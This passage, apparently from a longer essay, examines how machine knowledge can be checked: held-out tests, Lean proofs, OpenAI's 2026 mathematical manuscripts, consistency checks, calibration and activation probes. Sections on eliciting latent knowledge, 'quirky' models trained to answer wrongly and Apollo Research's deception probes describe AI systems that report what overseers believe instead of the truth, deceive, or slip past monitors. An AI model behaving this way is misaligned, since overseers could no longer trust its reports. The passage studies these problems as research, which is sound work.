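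Users may still be able to learn from it. Jennifer Lackey imagines a devout creationist who teaches her pupils about evolution from sound textbooks, because she thinks a teacher should. She doesn't believe that humans evolved from earlier species, so on most accounts she doesn't know it. But her pupils seem to learn it from her, since what she tells them reliably matches the evidence. If so, a model could give its users knowledge even if it knows nothing itself. But the teacher has chosen to report what the textbooks say, and her pupils can hold her responsible if she misleads them.

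We infer the temperature from a thermometer's reading because we have good reason to think that the two match, so we gain knowledge without taking the thermometer's word for anything. A user who knows that a model is reliable on a certain kind of question can gain at least this sort of knowledge from it. Unlike a thermometer, a model can also offer reasons when asked, but it generates them in the same way as the answer, so they add little unless the user can check them independently. If the model cites an article, it helps the user find a source, and she can learn from the author's testimony by reading it.

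A thermometer measures one quantity, and its makers can print its range on the case, but a chatbot answers questions about almost anything, and its reliability varies with the subject and the wording. People's reliability also varies, but in familiar ways. We trust a plumber about pipes and not about tax law, and we expect a Go champion to notice threats that an amateur would notice. KataGo shows that this expectation can fail badly for a machine. So a user who learns that a model has done well in a medical exam has some reason to trust it on similar questions. But she has less reason to trust it than she would a doctor on something so simple that no examiner would think to ask.

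## How machine knowledge can be checked

People who trust a machine because of its record need to establish that record. This is easy only where they can find out the truth without the machine. Sometimes they can wait and see what happens, and in mathematics they can ask for a proof. On many other questions, they can only compare the machine's answers with one another or look at its internal states. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose that people base their trust in AI agents on properties they can verify, such as competence and falsifiability, whether or not the agents have justified beliefs, but how well people can verify these properties depends on the question.

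### Testing on cases the system hasn't seen

The most direct check is to test a system on cases whose outcomes the testers know or will soon learn. These cases must not be in the system's training data, or it could repeat the answers from memory. A corpus of trillions of words may well contain an old exam and its answers, so the safest questions are ones that nobody could have answered when training ended. The unpublished protein structures in the CASP contest nearly meet this standard.

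Passing a test shows that a system gets cases of this kind right about as often as it did in the test, however it reached its answers. But a pass, like Norman's 200 correct hunches, is weak evidence about rare errors. If a system makes no mistakes on n independent cases, the testers can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 cases without an error.

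The test cases also have to resemble the ones people will use the system on, and the generality problem makes it hard to say which resemblances matter. KataGo had a superb record in ordinary games of Go but lost when an opponent steered it into an unusual one.

### When few of the hypotheses are true

A system's success rate in a test can differ greatly from the share of its discoveries that are real. Suppose researchers have 10,000 hypotheses about which drugs treat which diseases, and 1% of them are true. They screen the hypotheses with a system that correctly classifies 95% of the true ones and 95% of the false ones.

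| | System answers "true" | System answers "false" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 true hypotheses | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 false hypotheses | 495 | 9,405 |

The system labels 590 hypotheses as true, but only 95 of them are, so about 16% of its positive calls are correct. This is the same share as for the imagined classifier of criminals' faces.

Screening is still useful. Only five of the 9,410 rejected hypotheses are true, and true ones are 16 times as common among the 590 that passed as they were at the start. A second test that is also right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the first one's, would leave about 90 true hypotheses and 25 false ones, so 78% of those remaining would be true. A second test that makes the same mistakes as the first would add no information, because all 590 would pass again.

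Nobody knows how many hypotheses about open questions are true. Most of the pairs of medical topics that Don Swanson could have read about presumably yield no useful discovery. If one pair in 10,000 led to a treatment, fewer than one in 500 of this system's positive predictions would be right.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians can check a machine's claim without waiting for any outcome if it comes with a formal proof. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. The author states the theorem in Lean and breaks the argument into small steps that each apply a fixed rule. A short program called the kernel then checks every step. The check is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, and whether or not anyone can understand it.

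If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. Authors can leave a gap by writing the keyword "sorry" in place of a step, and they can add their own axioms, so a careful reader checks for both.

Formal proof partly answers Thomas Tymoczko's worry about the four-colour theorem. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of it that Coq, another proof checker, accepted. Anyone who believes the theorem because of this proof still relies on a computer, but on a small kernel that has checked thousands of other proofs rather than a long program written for one problem.

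Until recently, few proofs went through this process, because formalising a long argument took experts years. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how quickly that changed. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a swarm of AI agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in some 13 million lines of code. In November, the company Axiom Math announced a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous proof that probably no single person had ever checked. Axiom says that in the process it found 96 minor errors that human checks had missed in 47 published papers.

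Lean doesn't guarantee that a formal statement means what people intended. For example, subtracting one natural number from another in Lean never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. The statement "if n − 5 = 0, then n = 5" is therefore false in Lean, although it is true with ordinary subtraction. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because it produces a statement that is easier to prove than the intended one. Lean will accept a proof that every even prime number above ten is a perfect square, since there are no such primes. A person has to check that the statement and its definitions match what mathematicians mean, which is usually much less work than reading the proof.

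### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The largest test of these methods so far began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and a typical result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims to have completely solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

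By one count, 42% of the mathematical results OpenAI published, or about 156, came with a complete Lean proof, though Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. OpenAI warned that some of the rest might contain errors, and it withdrew three manuscripts within about a day and corrected 14 more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a wrong sign invalidated the central argument of one withdrawn manuscript and a construction used in the other two. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

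These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. The actual error rate is at least that high, because nobody had checked most of the others. Withdrawing a proof doesn't show that its theorem is false, since another argument might still establish it.

The best-confirmed result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, which remains open, is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a proof that none has a real part above 7/8. Earlier mathematicians had excluded only a thin, narrowing region. Leech and colleagues cite a separate repetition of the Lean check, which also succeeded. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, so it is unlikely to mean something other than what was intended.

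Other results are much less secure. One manuscript gives a 62-page argument that no procedure can decide, for every equation of a certain common kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. The argument relies on two other new results from the same release, and no one had confirmed either of them when Leech and colleagues wrote. A mistake in either could invalidate it, as the wrong sign did with the two manuscripts that depended on it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts close to his own field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of 38 of the 372 families, found new constructions, but also adaptations of earlier work that need fuller acknowledgement. It warns readers not to treat its labels as a count of verified results.

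Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of those without a Lean proof may contain serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Those failures would help outsiders judge the unverified results, because a convincing proof deserves more trust if the model usually gives up on problems it can't solve than if it often writes convincing but wrong proofs for them.

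An earlier, smaller release has held up well. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI had announced in August and found no confirmed substantive error remaining in any main result. One apparent error arose because extracting the text from a PDF had removed the bar over a symbol.

### A verified theorem with an unverified explanation

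Even where Lean has confirmed a result, people may not understand it. One of the October manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The manuscript has a Lean proof, but the day after the release, the computer scientist Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human had yet understood it. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked towards proving the conjecture for many years, found much of the text unclear. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes another mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and would have thrown it in the bin if he had received it as a journal editor.

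The written proof may also be wrong when the Lean proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed this with the function p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1, but p(0) is 1. When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

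Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous result, its September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. One bound in the paper requires control over four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean code requires five and so proves something weaker. Anders Hansen nevertheless thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

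They also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that doing so is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but a person can still read nine lines of Lean and see whether they state the right theorem.

Five physicists did much the same with a later OpenAI result on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces. In November 2026 they announced they were satisfied that the theory is mathematically consistent. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they had checked whether the formalisation, about a million lines long, corresponds to the problem, and found that it does. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. They have excellent grounds for believing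 the theorem, but they do not yet fully understand why it is true.

### Looking for contradictions

Most answers can't be formally proved, and many can't soon be checked against an observable outcome. Testers can still catch some errors by looking for answers that contradict one another. A model that named both Berlin and Hamburg as Germany's capital must have been wrong at least once, and a tester can see this without knowing which city is the capital.

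In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr applied this idea to tasks where people couldn't judge the answers directly. They found that a very strong chess program sometimes gave quite different evaluations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 sometimes forecast that a sporting record would get worse in later years, although a record can only stay the same or improve.

The inconsistency of a model's forecasts can be measured by how much money a bettor who relied on them would be certain to lose. Suppose a model gives a bill a 60% chance of becoming law this year and a 60% chance of failing. The bettor should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bill passes, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it fails. Someone who sells the bettor both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever happens, for a guaranteed profit of 20 cents. In 2025 Paleka and colleagues used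 guaranteed profits of this kind to measure how inconsistent language models' forecasts were. More consistent models also tended to be more accurate, so the check can give some evidence of accuracy before the outcomes are known.

If a system contradicts itself, at least one of its answers is wrong, but consistent answers can still be false. A well-read astrologer, for example, may never contradict herself. Engineers can also produce consistency directly. Fierro and colleagues describe systems with a "belief bank", a component that adjusts a model's answers until they fit together. It may correct a false answer to match several true ones, but if most of the related answers are false, it may change a true answer to match them.

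### Agreement among models

Asking several models the same question is useful only to the extent that they make different mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

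Several AI checks can agree that a proof is sound when it contains an error. Mathematicians recently used AI to help prove the Manin constant conjecture in number theory. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that twelve separate rounds of checking, by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, found no error in an early draft. A system called OSVerify then found one, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If each of the twelve checks had independently had an even chance of finding the mistake, the chance of all twelve missing it would have been 1 in 4,096. Either the mistake was much harder to find than that, or the models tended to miss the same errors.

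OSVerify divides the work between two agents. One goes through a proof piece by piece and proposes possible errors, and the other decides whether each is real. Its developers tested it with a deliberately weak model on 94 attempted solutions to research problems, of which 59 were invalid. When allowed to reject at most 5% of the valid solutions, OSVerify caught 58% of the invalid ones, or 62% after further training, while a majority vote of 16 separate verdicts caught 36%. Changing how the model searches for errors evidently helps more than asking it the same question again. OSVerify also found a significant mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed these mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

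A model's disapproval can be weak evidence too. When Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the October release, the model described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". Without checking the proof, a reader can't tell whether the model found a real error or made one itself.

### Stated confidence

A user could safely rely on a fallible model if it were less confident whenever it was more likely to be wrong. Forecasters are well calibrated if about 80% of the claims they give an 80% probability turn out to be true, and likewise for every other probability.

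Pretraining tends to produce good calibration on multiple-choice questions, and posttraining can make it worse. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI measured the average gap between the model's probabilities and its accuracy on part of a standard exam. The gap was 0.007 before posttraining and 0.074 afterwards. Models have also been badly overconfident about hard questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of about 2,500 expert-written questions, GPT-4o got about 3% right with a calibration error of about 89%. GPT-5 did much better in 2025, getting about 25% right with an error of about 50%, but a user would still have learned little from its stated confidence.

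Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that ordinary exams encourage this. If a wrong answer costs nothing, a guess with any chance of success beats admitting ignorance. They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, and then scoring a right answer as 1, "I don't know" as 0 and a wrong answer as −3. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects

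p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points for giving it, which is more than zero only if p is above 0.75. OpenAI's own figures show why the scoring matters. On a set of short factual questions, its o4-mini model answered almost everything, with 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. By accuracy alone, the first model looks slightly better.

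To be useful, a model's confidence must be well calibrated and also higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues tested a way to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They asked the model the same question several times, grouped the answers by meaning and measured how much the meanings varied. This variation separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 when they treated every difference in wording as a difference in meaning. But the method can't detect a misconception that the model repeats every time.

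Calibration is also hard to use where nobody knows the truth, because testers can measure it only on questions they can settle and have to assume that it carries over to the ones they can't.

### Reading the truth from activations

Instead of asking a model how confident it is, researchers can try to read the answer from its activations. If h is the list of activations that a statement produces, a typical probe computes

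p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)),

where w is a list of weights and b is a single number. Researchers choose w and b so that p is close to 1 for statements they know to be true, such as "Paris is in France", and close to 0 for ones they know to be false. They then test the probe on other statements. If it succeeds, they hope to use it on statements whose truth they don't know.

A successful probe may be detecting something other than truth, as did those that Levinstein and Herrmann tested on negated sentences, or information that the model never uses. Researchers can test for both problems. But the labels come from people, so they are wrong wherever people are mistaken, and improving the probe can't fix that.

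### Eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. One network predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it in front of the lens, so the owner still sees a diamond on the screen. The network's internal states may represent the theft, since this could help it predict what the camera will show if someone later moves the photograph. When the owner asks whether the diamond is still there, she wants those states to determine the answer.

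She could train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions from the first network's activations. For training, she uses cases that people have examined and labelled. Two very different reporters could do well:

- A direct translator answers according to what the first network represents about the vault.
- A human simulator works out what a person looking at the screen would believe, and gives that answer.

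The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so those training examples can't distinguish them. If people make any mistakes, training wrongly favours the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get ten wrong because a photograph misled them. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 990 because training counts its correct answers in the other ten cases as errors.

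Christiano and colleagues considered many remedies, such as better-informed labellers and penalties for complex or slow reporters. For each, they described a possible situation in which training would still produce a human simulator. They were looking for a method that would work even in the worst case, so their counterexamples don't show that real training usually has this result. But the counterexamples do show that high accuracy on labelled examples isn't enough to tell which kind of reporter someone has trained.

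The problem is most serious when the machine knows more than its examiners, which is also when people most want to learn from it. A student who wants full marks from a teacher with outdated views faces a similar choice between giving the answer they think is right and the one the teacher will mark as right.

### Contrast-consistent search

If human labels are the difficulty, one response is to do without them. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which uses only the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. They turned each question into a pair, one version with the answer "yes" and one with "no". A probe gives the first a probability p⁺ and the second a probability p⁻. Training minimises

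(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from meeting that condition by always answering 0.5. The loss is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, but only 0.0025 when they are 0.95 and 0.05. The formula doesn't specify which answers are true, so the researchers still have to determine whether a high value means "true" or "false".

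Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was about four percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when the researchers used prompts designed to make a model answer wrongly. The result was impressive because the method seemed to detect what a model knew without using any correct answers to train the probe.

Levinstein and Herrmann objected that truth isn't the only property that exactly one member of each pair has. "Most people believe this" and "this agrees with Wikipedia" behave in nearly the same way. In their experiments, the method found probes with very low loss whose accuracy was close to chance. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that a probe for an arbitrary feature can satisfy the formula. They added the word "banana" or "shed" at random to film reviews, and the method often learned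 which word was present instead of whether the review was positive. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the method often found that opinion.

The last experiment resembles the diamond problem. Alice's belief is the sort of thing a human simulator reports, and a formula based only on consistency gives no reason to prefer the truth to Alice's belief.

### Recent attempts

Researchers have since made more progress by testing probes in cases where they know what the model represents. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. Probes trained only on Alice prompts were then tested on Bob prompts, where they recovered 89% of the performance gap between truthful and untruthful answers, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train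 the probes. So the models still represented the right answer when they gave the wrong one. But the researchers had created these mistakes through further training, and a model that makes mistakes without such training may not represent the correct answer.

In a 2025 study, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues looked for knowledge that models have but don't express. Using three models with public parameters, they generated 1,000 answers to each factual question and measured knowledge by how often a scoring method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. A probe on the models' activations revealed about 40% more knowledge, on average, than methods that used only their outputs. For some questions, the probe always ranked the correct answer first, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. If that counts as knowing, testing a model only by its answers will miss some of what it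 knows.

Also in 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes to detect when a model was deceiving someone. With the threshold set so that the probe wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it detected 95–99% of deceptive responses in their tests. They still judged this too weak for a robust defence, and one reason to agree is that deception may be rare. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive and the probe detected 95% of those, only about 9% of the responses it flagged would be deceptive.

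The "activation oracle", which Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced in December 2025, is the closest thing yet to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues described. It is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. It could recover facts that had been added to a model by further training and were absent from the text the model was processing. It matched or beat earlier methods of reading activations on all four of the researchers' tests. But its training also relied on questions whose answers the researchers knew, so nothing guarantees that it acts as a direct translator on questions whose answers they don't know.

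Gurnee and colleagues published a method in 2026 that lists the words a model's activations make it more likely to say. The method doesn't use truth labels, but it gives weaker evidence of knowledge than methods that do, because a model can be disposed to repeat a popular myth as easily as a fact.

### Which differences defeat which checks

Machine knowledge can differ from human knowledge in its sources, representations, content or justification, and each difference can make a check fail at a different point.

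An unusual source of knowledge weakens agreement more than it weakens other checks. Agreement among ten models trained on much the same text may be closer to the word of one witness than to the agreement of ten historians who studied in different archives. Exams also fail as a check when the training text includes them. Programs that learn without human text avoid both problems, but those that practise only against themselves can share a weakness that any amateur would notice.

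Probes are most likely to fail when a network's representations are unfamiliar, because researchers have to guess which distinctions the network makes. With a network trained on Othello, they at first guessed wrong. Unfamiliar representations also make it risky to generalise from a test. A teacher who sees a pupil add 36 and 59 can predict which other sums the pupil will manage, but someone who doesn't know how a network adds has to test it on those other sums too.

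If nobody can follow the grounds for a machine's claim, a referee can't check them by reading a proof. Asking the machine for its reasons is also unreliable, because a model's explanation of a sum may describe carrying the 1 when the model did no such thing. Tests on new cases and formal proof still work, because neither depends on anyone's understanding. That is why the physicists could accept the result on Yang–Mills.

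Content that people can't express is the hardest to check. Lean needs a formal statement, a probe needs labelled examples, and a search for contradictions needs someone who can tell which claims conflict. If a machine had a concept that no person could grasp, none of these methods would work on claims that used it. People could still test the machine's use of the concept by playing against it or acting on its predictions, or they could try to learn the concept from examples, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's concepts. A long record of success would show that the machine knew something, but it wouldn't let people check any particular claim.
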